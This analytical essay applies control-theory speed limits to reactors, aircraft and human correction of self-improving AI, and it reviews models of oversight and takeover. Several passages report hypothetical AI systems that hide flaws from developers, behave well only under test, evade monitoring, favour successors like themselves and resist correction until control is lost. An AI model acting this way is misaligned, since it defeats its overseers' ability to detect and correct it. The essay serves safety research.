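| 2β | 0.05 s | 0.11 s |

A reactor is prompt critical when ρ equals β. Above that point, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, so the delay in releasing the other neutrons no longer slows it. As ρ rises from half of β to one and a half times β, the doubling time shrinks about 45-fold. A reactor therefore has no single p, unlike the stick or the X-29 at a fixed speed. A seemingly modest change in reactivity can take a plant from a state that leaves minutes to respond to one in which power grows too fast for any mechanical rod to stop it.

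### Chernobyl in Stein's account

In the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, cooling water boiled in some 1,600 tubes that ran through a block of graphite. The graphite sustained the chain reaction, while the water restrained it by absorbing neutrons. When more water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the power rose, which produced more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. At full power other effects outweighed this feedback, but at low power the reactor was unstable.

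The operators were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it coasted to a stop. In Stein's account, thermal power first fell to 30 MW, about 1 percent of normal. The operators brought it back to 200 MW by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, although the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 MW. They also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Once the test began, steam built up in the core. The automatic controller drove in its three available groups of rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow, and the power rose to perhaps 100 times the rated level.

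From the recorded power, Stein estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second. In the simplified reactor model, this rate requires a reactivity of about 1.2β, just beyond prompt criticality. A person can keep up with that rate by hand, as when balancing a ten-foot stick, but the emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core. The power would have grown 20- to 55-fold in two seconds.

Stein blamed the designers as well as the operators. The designers had relied on written rules to keep the reactor out of its unstable range when they could have installed equipment to enforce those rules. He argued that the reactor could have shut itself down in time if the circuits had not been disabled.

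### What the later investigation changed

Stein based his account on a 1986 seminar, when the main information came from Soviet experts who blamed the operators. After two Soviet commissions reopened the case, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised that view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, which contradicts Stein on several points. No rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW at the time. The operators had blocked the shutdown signal from the turbines, but the procedures allowed this and even required it at low power. The protection against low water in the steam drums was still working.

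Each emergency rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully withdrawn. As the rod started to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown first sped up the reaction there. Wrong-way responses like this limit how fast a controller can act, though the strength of this one varied with the position of the rods and the distribution of power.

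The operators had put the reactor in the state where the effect was worst. They were supposed to keep a reserve of at least 15 rods' worth of control in the core, but a calculation after the accident put it at 8. One of the Soviet commissions reported that with a reserve of 7, the rods would add reactivity for the first eight seconds after the shutdown signal. The operators pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40. Alarms for excessive and rapidly rising power followed three seconds later, and at 1:23:49 a signal indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the rods jammed about halfway down.

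An automatic shutdown at the start of the test would have used the same rods, so the IAEA's advisers rejected the claim that the blocked turbine signal would have saved the reactor. They wrote that such a shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner. Faster rods of the same design would also have pushed the water out sooner. The flaw was a better example of a generic fault than the one Stein had chosen, because nearly all the emergency rods had it. Engineers had found it at another plant in 1983, and the chief designer had promised a correction, but it was never made.

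The operators also lacked information. The computer that calculated the rod reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle. At low power they had to rely on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height, which could not show how power was divided between the top and bottom of the core. Just before the accident the upper and lower halves were behaving almost as separate reactors, so even a correct reading of total power would not have shown the danger in the lower half.

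The cause of the final rise is still uncertain. The slowing pumps probably let more steam form, and the rods then probably made the rise much worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, argued in NEI Magazine that the automatic controller had coped with the slowing pumps and that power did not rise during the turbine's 36-second run-down. He had an obvious interest in the question, but if he was right, the loop that Stein described as too slow was still keeping the reactor under control when the operators pressed the button.

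The IAEA's advisers did not clear the operators, who had carried on with the test in a state nobody had analysed, but they agreed with Stein that the shutdown system was too slow and that safety should not have depended on quick action by the staff. In the remaining reactors of this type, engineers removed the water column below the rods, cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds and added a separate system of 24 rods that acts within 2.5 seconds. They also put more absorbers in the core and enriched the fuel, which made the plant less unstable by weakening the effect of steam. Even the faster system is useful only if it acts early, because at Stein's growth rate power would multiply at least 40-fold in 2.5 seconds.

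### How far chosen cases go

Stein chose these examples to illustrate a lecture, and he included the Gripen and Chernobyl because they had failed. Nobody has counted the unstable plants that ran for years with similar ratios of bandwidth to p, so the cases can't show how much the risk of an accident rises as that ratio falls. Grauer's collection of models is the closest thing to a systematic record, but it relates p to margins, not to accidents.

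The X-29 completed its flights without an accident at 6.7 times p by Stein's estimate, and at less than 4 times p by Grauer's average fit. This one case is enough to show that Stein's recommended factor of ten is a safety margin, not a condition for control. Single failures can also reveal mechanisms that a simple calculation leaves out, such as the Gripen's loss of bandwidth during large movements or a reactor shutdown system that first increases power.

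These records are much weaker evidence that speed was the cause. At Chernobyl the rods were slow, but they also acted in the wrong direction, the instruments were inadequate, and the operators had changed the test as they went along. Any of these might have been enough to turn a difficult situation into a disaster. The outcomes also don't track speed, since the X-29 diverged about twice as fast as the Gripen and three to four times as fast as Stein's estimate for Chernobyl. Isolating the effect of speed would require comparing plants that differ in p and little else, which was possible in the virtual-stick experiment but isn't with accident records.

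## The argument that human correction of AI has a speed limit

The argument that people could become too slow to correct AI systems has three premises:

1. Some faults in AI systems amplify themselves, so that the larger the fault is, the faster it grows.
2. People need time to notice a fault, decide what to do and change the system.
3. If the fault grows too much in that time, the correction fails, however good people's intentions are.

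Control theory supports the third premise, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The first is much less certain, and some of the best-known versions of the argument leave it out.

### Wiener and the two time scales

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build. But he argued that because machines work much faster than people, that understanding might come long after the machine has finished its task. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit a wall.

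Wiener's evidence included checkers programs that learned from experience and beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He expected that designers and operators would not see many of the steps such programs took, so they might have the power to intervene but not the information. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles are healthy but the patient can't feel the position of the body and so can't stand. He concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere, people had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

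None of Wiener's examples involves a fault that amplifies itself. In one, a factory fills its owner's warehouse with unsaleable bottles until he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If production was constant and he had noticed after three months, he would have had half as many bottles. If production had doubled every month, noticing then would have left him with a ninth as many. The owner has to stop before he runs out of money, but the factory has no unstable mode. He can run the factory safely by checking the warehouse twice a year if he can afford six months of unsold bottles.

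### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added self-amplification to the argument. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he compared self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies away if it causes fewer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* put this average, called k, at about 1.0006 for the reactor with all the neutron absorbers removed. Fermi let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes.

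Yudkowsky pointed out that a pile with k = 0.9994 is physically almost identical to one with k = 1.0006 but behaves very differently. If improvements to an AI system trigger further improvements, a small change might take it across a similar threshold. He called the analogy inexact. A pile repeats the same reaction, whereas an AI system can't make the same improvement to the same code twice and has to find a new one each time, so its growth would be less smooth and harder to calculate. One reader objected that Fermi had a precise, testable model, while Yudkowsky had no mathematical model, so the story only made a takeoff plausible.

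In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the following month, Yudkowsky described recursion as the step from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), which makes progress depend on the level already reached and not just on time. He conceded that growth can stall for a very long time if F is flat or bounded, and said this is why self-optimizing compilers don't take off. A commenter replied that it was an open question which AI systems would have the required kind of F.

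Delayed neutrons kept the growth of Chicago Pile-1 slow, but would not have if k had exceeded 1 by 0.65 percent. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling published as an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Fermi prevented a disaster because he understood this margin in advance, not because of his safety measures. It adds that he could have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo test bomb did not know that lithium-7 would react, and the yield was three times what they expected.

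The pile is also an example of successful feedback. In Yudkowsky's own account, Fermi withdrew the last control rod in steps and waited each time for the reading to level off. An automatic emergency rod shut the pile down that morning while it was still below the critical point. Smyth reports that the team took measurements throughout construction to predict the point at which the pile would become critical and to avoid reaching it by accident. Fermi knew from theory what to look for, but he also needed the measurements. The pile became critical when only partly complete, which showed that earlier experiments had given values of k that were too low.

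### Speed as a general risk

Katja Grace and two co-authors make a broader version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), where x-risk means a risk to humanity's existence. They argue that AI may change technology and society very quickly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control. Events could become so fast that people have almost no part in them, and a future people aren't choosing is likely to be bad by their standards. Like Wiener, they use the example of a car, whose stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts.

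The argument covers four things that might speed up: the actions of AI systems, the development of new AI systems, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and changes in society. Each is a different system to control, with its own rate and delay. An agent that acts in milliseconds may need an automatic monitor that is just as fast, but this doesn't determine how often a company should review its models. A system can also be fast without being unstable, and if its errors die out by themselves, it doesn't need a fast controller.

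One of the five counterarguments AI Impacts lists is that the destruction of humanity would be such a rare event that the burden of proof should be high. Another is that the argument also seems to apply to many other technologies, so it may not identify the dangerous ones. A third is that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies do. A fourth is that deliberate steering may have played little part in keeping civilization going, in which case civilization may be more like a stable system than like a stick balanced on a palm.

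The remaining counterargument, that AI will also help people detect and respond to risks faster, is the strongest, because the limits depend on the product pτ. If AI makes faults grow ten times faster and correction ten times faster, pτ stays the same. But it rises if one step of the correction stays slow. Suppose a fault grows at 5 percent a week and takes six weeks to correct: two to notice it, two to decide what to do and two to change the system. The fault grows 1.35-fold in that time. If the fault's growth and every step except the decision become ten times faster, the delay falls only to 2.4 weeks, and the fault grows 3.3-fold before it is corrected.

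### Millidge's case for feedback

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025) that feedback makes it much easier to keep an AI system aligned during recursive self-improvement (RSI). He objects to the view that, because any small error would grow, developers must give the system exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself. He compares that approach to launching a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. Tiny errors at launch would become misses of millions of kilometres, and a physicist who didn't know about feedback might conclude that spaceflight is impossible. Real spacecraft reach Mars because engineers measure the error on the way and correct it with thrusters.

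With feedback, an AI system's values only have to start close enough to the target for correction to work, and Millidge thinks that current models such as Claude may already be close enough. The controller can rely on a simple approximate model of the plant as long as it keeps the deviation small. The controller itself can also be much simpler than the plant. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without simulating the movement of the air, and hunger and thirst control much of what animals do. This matters because relatively simple systems will probably have to oversee far more capable ones.

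Millidge also thinks developers have unusually good sensors and actuators. They can inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), internal activity and code, and they can retrain or edit the model directly. He accepts that using this access fully will probably require large advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

His most important point is that developers can pause an AI system after each round of self-improvement and take as long as they need to test and correct it, whereas a stick keeps falling while the person balancing it reacts. He expects a mostly aligned system not to resist. He thinks that even without pauses, rounds involving retraining will probably take weeks or months, which leaves time for people to take part. He does not propose halting AI progress as a whole, and considers such a halt very unlikely.

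Control theory supports most of this but adds conditions. Correction works from a smaller region if faults grow faster or people respond more slowly, and a rough model is good enough only if the available bandwidth is well above p. Simple controllers do work, but the thermostat is an easy case because a room is a stable plant. An upright pole is unstable, so a simple controller can balance it only if the controller is also fast.

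Pausing the system between rounds removes the speed requirement, but people still have to measure accurately. Suppose each round multiplies the deviation by a factor a, and after each round people pause the system, measure the deviation to within ε and cancel what they have measured. The next round turns the remaining error into as much as aε, so a longer pause helps only if it makes the measurement more accurate. The discrete-time form of the integral in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* leads to the same factor, since the peak sensitivity is at least a when time is counted in rounds. If a round enlarges hidden faults tenfold, people have to measure them ten times more accurately than if it leaves them unchanged.

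The pause also has to cover everything in which the fault is growing. Stopping one model doesn't stop copies already in use elsewhere, or a competitor's model with the same fault.

### Jumps, thresholds and missing measurements

Readers on LessWrong, where Millidge also posted the essay, raised several objections. One wrote that control theory usually assumes continuous variables, while self-improvement proceeds in finite changes, and even a small change might make a large difference to the results. The limits have discrete-time versions, so change in rounds is not a problem in itself. Large jumps are more serious, because if a single round takes the deviation outside the recoverable region, no controller can bring it back, however fast it is.

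The same reader warned that behaviour may change at certain capability thresholds, which would make trends misleading. A reactor has such a threshold at prompt criticality. If AI development has one too, the value of p measured below the threshold may be far lower than the value above it.

Another commenter doubted that developers have a usable target or sensor, because they have only a vague idea of the values they want and no reliable way to tell how far a model is from them. If they could measure that distance, the commenter argued, they could adjust the weights directly and wouldn't need control theory. An imperfect measure would tend to become unreliable once developers optimized for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The point about the sensor is strong, but even with a perfect measurement, developers would still need feedback because the next round can introduce new faults.

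In a further reply, a commenter denied that pessimists about AI rely on amplification at all. The commenter, who did not share their pessimism, said they expect the first capable systems to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only because they are too weak to gain from resisting. As the systems become more capable, pessimists expect the goals to stay wrong and the resistance to grow. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that strongly optimized AI agents pursue misaligned goals and resist correction more as they become better able to undermine human oversight, until the loss of control is irreversible.

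In this scenario the deviation stays the same while people's control authority, U, falls. This creates a deadline, as in Wiener's examples, because people have to correct the goals before U becomes too small. Even a slow correction succeeds if it finishes in time. The pessimists may be right about this scenario, but Bode's integral and the e^(pτ) bounds are not evidence for it.

### What the terms refer to in AI

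*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people discuss loss of control without first defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which covers governments and teachers as well as machines. To achieve a goal, people need a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop can fail because indicators lag behind events, because nobody can reach a decision or because the intervention comes at the wrong time. Each of these adds to the delay τ.

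People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give as examples courts swamped with fake evidence and journals with fake submissions. This limit is similar to the one on data rate, because people have the power to reject a fake but can't examine everything that arrives.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, using "control" for operational measures that people take in advance or in real time. A correction loop can also include later reviews, since a review of one model can change the next. Control-theory terms therefore refer to different things depending on whether the plant is a single AI agent at work or a series of models.

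| Term | One AI agent at work | A series of models that help build their successors |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The agent and the systems it can reach | The development process, including the AI systems that do part of the work |
| Deviation | Harm the agent has done or set in motion | The gap between a model's aims or behaviour and what its developers intended |
| Sensor | Logs, automatic monitors, human reviewers | Evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, interpretability |
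| Actuator | Stopping the agent, revoking its access, undoing its changes | Retraining, editing or withdrawing a model |
| Delay | From the first harmful action until the intervention takes effect | From the first appearance of a fault until a corrected model replaces the faulty one |
| Control authority | The most harm people can undo in a given time | The largest fault that retraining can remove in a given time |

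Deviation and sensor are the hardest terms to match to something in AI correction. The lean of a stick is a single number that anyone can check, whereas a model can go wrong in many ways at once, and developers may disagree about which matter. The sensor may also depend on the plant. If a model behaves well only when tested, the measured deviation shrinks but the real one does not.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should make much more use of formal control theory. Much of the research consists of hard-to-generalize observations about particular models, and the field has no clear scheme for where different controls act or how they affect each other. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers. The lowest four are mostly physical or software systems, which engineers already know how to control. The next three cover training, behaviour and the model's internal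 workings, which developers can observe only in part. The top three cover values, interactions between AI systems, and society. When people discover a wrong objective in a high layer, they have to correct it in a lower one, for example by changing the training data.

Perrier illustrates the approach with a simple model of training:

w(t+1) = w(t) - u(t) + ξ(t)

Here w is the model's weights, u is the correction that the training program applies, and ξ is random noise. Each step multiplies the old weights by exactly 1, so errors accumulate as new noise arrives, but existing errors don't grow on their own. Perrier uses the equation to show how control theory could describe training, but the equation doesn't imply a speed limit. A slow controller lets the weights wander further, but only because more noise accumulates before it is corrected.

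### What might be growing

People who worry about the speed of AI may mean growth in capability, in misalignment, or in the share of AI work that is uncooperative. Any of these could grow exponentially, but only a deviation that causes its own further growth is an unstable mode.

Capability is the usual subject of theories of recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines. It uses the term recursive self-improvement for the whole range from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing most of it. Growth in capability may feed itself, but it isn't a deviation unless someone is trying to hold capability at a fixed level. Let y be capability and x the size of a fault:

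y' = gy

x' = px + u

The unstable mode in x depends on p, not on g. If p is zero, the fault stays the same size however fast capability grows, and a correction that would remove it today would also remove it next year. The delay still matters, because a more capable system can do more damage with the same fault. But rapid growth in capability makes the correction itself harder only if it also raises p, lengthens the delay or reduces people's control authority.

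Misalignment amplifies itself if AI systems pass on enlarged faults to their successors. Suppose that each generation multiplies the existing misalignment by a and adds a new error w. After ten generations the total is 2w if a is 0.5, 10w if a is 1 and 113w if a is 1.5. Only the last case is unstable. If developers only make a fresh mistake of about the same size in each generation, the total grows steadily but not exponentially. Neither Yudkowsky nor Millidge estimates the value of a.

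Uncooperative AI work is work that acts against the developers' aims, for example by hiding flaws in a new model. If its amount grows at rate g₁ and the amount of cooperative work at rate g₂, the uncooperative share s follows

s' = (g₁ - g₂)s(1 - s)

While s is small, this is an unstable mode with p = g₁ - g₂. If both kinds of work double every month, the share doesn't change. If uncooperative work grows at 12 percent a month and cooperative work at 10 percent, the share takes almost three years to double, although the amount of each kind doubles in about six or seven months. The share would grow faster if, for instance, uncooperative systems helped choose their successors and favoured models like themselves.

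### When the limit carries over

The speed limit applies to human correction of AI only if four conditions hold, and each corresponds to a different result in control theory.

| Condition | Result it rests on | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The deviation amplifies itself (p > 0) | Bode's integral, with a total of πp, and the data-rate theorem, with a minimum of p/ln 2 | Slow correction prolongs errors but doesn't let them run away |
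| Nobody can pause the growth | Growth by a factor of e^(pτ) between measurement and correction | The time taken doesn't matter, only the growth in each round and the accuracy of measurement |
| The delay can't shrink as fast as p rises | Leong and Doyle's lower bound of e^(pτ) on the peak of T, and the 2/p bound on the delay margin | pτ stays the same or falls, so correction gets no harder |
| Control authority is bounded | The recoverable region, (U/p)e^(-pτ) | A late correction can still work if it is strong enough |

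Bode's integral in its usual form, the peak of T and the 2/p bound are only rough guides for an organisation, because it can learn, hire more people or change its tests. The limits that hold for every causal controller still apply to it.

Those limits are enough to support the argument's third premise. If a fault doubles every month and takes three months to correct, it grows eightfold during the correction, so people have to detect it before it reaches an eighth of the largest size they can still correct. If the fault doubles only once a year, it grows by 19 percent in the same three months, and the delay hardly matters.

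No published work appears to apply Bode's integral itself to human oversight of AI. Applying it would require a value for p, the rate at which a fault grows when nobody corrects it. That rate is hard to observe because developers who notice a growing fault usually try to fix it.

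## Mathematical models of self-improving AI and its oversight

Nobody has measured how fast uncorrected faults in AI systems grow, but several researchers have written equations that would give a growth rate if someone supplied the parameter values. These equations model capability, drift from the developers' aims, or the share of AI work that acts against them.

### When small gains reproduce themselves

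Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a development process in which AI systems help to build their successors. Capability x is a logarithm: it rises by 0.69 each time the cost of a fixed set of research tasks halves. It grows according to

x'(t) = r f(x(t)) e^(Φ(x(t - τ_d)))

Here r is the pace of research without help from AI, and f falls as the remaining discoveries get harder. The exponential is the boost from AI tools. It depends on earlier capability because an improvement takes time τ_d to go through training, testing and release before it speeds up research.

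Suppose that capability gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. For small leads the equation becomes

ξ'(t) = -vσ ξ(t) + vg ξ(t - τ_d)

where v is the current speed of progress. The hardening rate σ is the proportional loss of research productivity per unit of x, as easy discoveries run out. The gain g is the proportional increase in productivity per unit of x, from better AI tools. Burtsev splits g into a, the gain if every improvement reached the next system, and χ, the share that actually gets there.

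A solution of the form e^(λt) must satisfy λ + vσ = vg e^(-λτ_d). On the boundary between growth and decay λ is zero, so the delay factor equals 1 and the condition is g = σ. Burtsev therefore defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = g/σ = χa/σ

A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Neither the delay nor the speed of research affects this threshold, so a larger budget alone can't move a process from one side to the other.

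The delay does limit how fast a lead can grow. Dividing the condition for λ by vσ gives 1 + λ/(vσ) = R e^(-λτ_d). For a growing lead the left side is more than 1, and therefore

λ < (ln R)/τ_d

The table shows how long a lead takes to double if R is 1.5.

| vσ (per year) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 17 years | 18 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
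| 10 | 7 weeks | 1 year |
| No limit | 0 | 10 months |

The first row uses the starting values from one of Burtsev's scenarios. That process is already self-amplifying, but a lead that doubles in 18 years would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. In the lower rows, research is fast and the delay becomes the main limit.

This delay is part of the plant, so lengthening it slows the growth that a controller must counter, whereas lengthening the controller's own delay τ makes control harder. If people need a time τ to respond, a lead grows in the meantime by a factor of less than R^(τ/τ_d). With R = 1.5, the lead grows to at most 1.5 times its initial size during a response that takes one development cycle, and at most 2.25 times during one that takes two. Control therefore becomes harder if the development cycle shortens while people respond at the same speed.

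Self-amplification also ends in this model. Burtsev assumes that a given style of research has a ceiling at x = 1 and that σ = 2/(1 - x), so R falls to zero near it. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks, at x = 0.8. Without recursive feedback, AGI arrives in 24 years, a figure he chose to match surveys of experts. The delay is six months, and χ rises from one half towards 1 as capability grows.

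| Gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a = 3, R exceeds 1 only between x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before AGI, yet ASI arrives 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. With a = 0.5, R stays well below 1, and ASI still arrives 22 years earlier. Capability can therefore grow much faster than institutions expect even if its growth is never self-amplifying.

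Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other. Each has its own reproduction number, which is increased by the improvements it picks up from the others. If three laboratories each have a number of 0.6 and gain 0.25 from each of the other two, the number for the group is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. The group is therefore unstable, although each laboratory would look stable in isolation. In his scenarios, an open network goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories, even though its research effort is one fifth smaller.

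Burtsev presents these numbers as illustrations and states that no direct measurements constrain the gain a, the shape of the ceiling or the rise of χ. To test the threshold, researchers would have to estimate g and σ separately over several generations of models. The theory would be wrong if leads kept growing while R was below 1, or if slower release cycles alone made them fade. A steep rise in benchmark scores would not test the theory, because a large research effort can produce such a rise at any value of R.

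### How strong present feedback loops are

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors derive a closely related threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They start from a standard economic model of innovation, in which the stock of technology A affects how quickly people add to it:

A' = cA^ε

The constant c stands for the researchers and other inputs, which Cunningham and his co-authors hold fixed. The exponent ε is an elasticity, so if A rises by 1 percent, the rate of discovery rises by ε percent. The growth rate A'/A is cA^(ε-1), which increases with A only if ε is greater than 1. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 13 percent if ε is 0.8 and raises it by 15 percent if ε is 1.2.

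The two thresholds are the same if x is the logarithm of A and Burtsev's delay is zero. His equation then gives ε = 1 + g - σ, so ε exceeds 1 exactly when g exceeds σ.

The economists have data that Burtsev lacks. Estimates from the history of software and AI algorithms put this basic loop below the threshold, so it is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. But these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. As AI does more of it, a rise in A also increases research labour, which the basic loop holds fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper, Tom Davidson and three co-authors find that automation can offset the growing difficulty of research in two ways. Advances in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The historical estimates show that any self-sustaining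 acceleration would have to come from such additional loops, but they don't measure how strong those loops are.

Cunningham and a co-author, Parker Whitfill, wrote a note about the paper for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They write that different definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. A company whose AI writes most of its code has a feedback loop by any definition, yet its progress could still slow down if ε is below 1.

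### Cooperative and uncooperative work

Faster capability growth makes AI harder to correct mainly if faults grow with it. A 2026 post from the AI research organisation EleutherAI, written mainly by David Johnston, models this. It divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to produce more of the same kind.

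Let q be the uncooperative share of AI work and h the amount of human work relative to AI work. With the post's central assumptions, the equations for the share are

q' = γ(F_u/F - q)

F_u = (1 - B)G

G = k(1 - q + h) + q

F = 1 + h - 0.7BG

The model measures time by the growth of AI work, so q' is the change in q while the amount of AI work grows by a factor of e. G is all the new uncooperative work before anyone intervenes. Part of it is leakage, which occurs at a rate k when people and cooperative systems produce uncooperative work by mistake. The rest comes from uncooperative work copying itself. B is the share that developers block, F_u is the uncooperative work that gets through, and F is all new work. The factor 0.7 is the fraction of blocked work that is lost, for instance because a filter discards it, and the remaining 0.3 goes to cooperative uses. The share q moves towards F_u/F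 at a speed set by the turnover rate γ.

Developers can block only faults they have both detected and repaired. If D is the detected share and ρ the repair rate, then in the long run

B = D · ρ/(1 + ρ)

D = (1 - q) / [(1 - q) + 1.01F + 2q]

The expression 1 - q represents cooperative work, which improves detection. The term 1.01F represents new kinds of failure that arise as automation expands, even if no system is trying to hide anything. The term 2q represents deliberate evasion. The factor of 2 means that uncooperative work is twice as productive at evading detection as cooperative work is at improving it.

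| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of 2.5%, divided by the detected share |
| Detected share today | 50% | Monitoring experiments and cybersecurity records, range 30 to 90% |
| Leakage k | 0.062 | Calculated by assuming that today's share is in balance |
| Repair rate ρ | 1.27 | Falling misbehaviour scores in five Anthropic model reports |
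| Self-copying of uncooperative work | Same as cooperative work | Assumption |
| Evasion advantage | 2 | Judgement, with 10 also considered possible |

With these values the uncooperative share settles at about 25 percent, well above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as the start of high risk. At that share, with human work negligible (h = 0), G is 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25, or about 0.30. Developers detect 34 percent of uncooperative work and block 19 percent, so 0.24 gets through. Total new work is 0.96, so the uncooperative share remains 0.24 / 0.96, or 0.25.

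The share rises from 5 percent because AI replaces human work, not because leakage gets worse. Human work is now five times as large as AI work, and leakage accounts for nearly nine tenths of G. At the 25 percent balance, more than four fifths of G comes from uncooperative work producing more uncooperative work.

### What faster repair achieves

The repair rate ρ is the speed at which known kinds of misbehaviour decline, divided by the speed at which the amount of AI work grows. EleutherAI estimates that the misbehaviour halves every four months and the work doubles every five, which gives a ρ of about 1.27. Solving the long-run equations for other repair speeds, with everything else unchanged, isolates the effect of ρ.

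| Time for known misbehaviour to halve | ρ | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.64 | 100% |
| 4 months | 1.27 | 25% |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 15% |
| 20 days | 7.6 | 10% |
| Instant | Infinite | 8% |

At 20 days, for example, developers repair 88 percent of what they detect. If q is 0.10, they detect 43 percent and so block 38 percent. G is 0.156, of which 0.096 gets through, again 10 percent of the 0.958 total.

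Doubling the repair time does much more harm than halving it does good. When repair takes eight months, the equations have no equilibrium short of complete takeover, because each increase in the uncooperative share weakens detection enough to cause another. Cutting repair time below about 20 days achieves little, because people can't repair what they haven't detected. EleutherAI reports the same limit of about 8 percent.

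The table also applies if AI speeds up while repair does not. If AI work doubled every 2.5 months and known misbehaviour still took four months to halve, ρ would be about 0.63, which again leads to takeover. EleutherAI notes that the speed of AI progress drops out of its equations, so a fast takeoff and a slow one follow the same path, but this is true only if repair and detection speed up in proportion to AI progress.

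Any one of three other changes would also bring the share below 10 percent: cutting leakage roughly in half, making uncooperative work about 30 percent less effective at copying itself, or roughly tripling the effort on monitoring. Changing only the human side, such as how much people leak or how well they monitor, has no lasting effect because human work becomes a negligible part of the total.

The central case has no unstable mode in the sense used for sticks and aircraft, because both kinds of work copy themselves equally well and p is therefore zero. Leakage steadily raises the share of uncooperative work, and the response weakens as detection falls. If detection stayed at 50 percent, the share would settle at about 16 percent. An unstable mode appears if uncooperative work copies itself better than cooperative work. At the top of the range that EleutherAI considers, a 35 percent advantage,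 a small share would double in about eight months if nobody corrected it. This growth rate is the closest thing in these models to a value for p, but it depends on an assumed number.

### Timing, warning signs and weaknesses

Failure in this model is gradual. AI work catches up with human work after about a year, with no abrupt change at that point. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years later, then takes more than three and a half more years to reach 20 percent.

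EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of values drawn from its uncertainty ranges. In 35 percent of these runs, the share stayed below 10 percent. Of the runs that ended above 20 percent, half crossed that level within about 1.4 years of AI work overtaking human work, and a quarter within about five months.

People in the model see only the misbehaviour they detect, which is a useful but unreliable sign of how a run will end. When AI work equals human work, a run has a 60 percent chance of ending well if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today, and a 29 percent chance if it is higher. But every run that ends well has a counterpart that ends badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two never differs by more than two percentage points. High observed misbehaviour can therefore justify an alarm, but people can't conclude that a run is safe because they observe little.

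The post lists several weaknesses in its model. The most important is that the model assumes all misbehaviour tends to produce more in later systems, which is mostly untrue today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did so, the share would settle at about 1.5 percent. The model also holds leakage and repair rates constant, although both could change as AI improves. In the model, developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work, which leaves out one drawback of strict monitoring. The model also becomes unrealistic when the share is high, because uncooperative systems might then attack oversight and alarmed developers might stop building. Adding random variation to leakage and self-copying lowers the proportion of good outcomes from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent.

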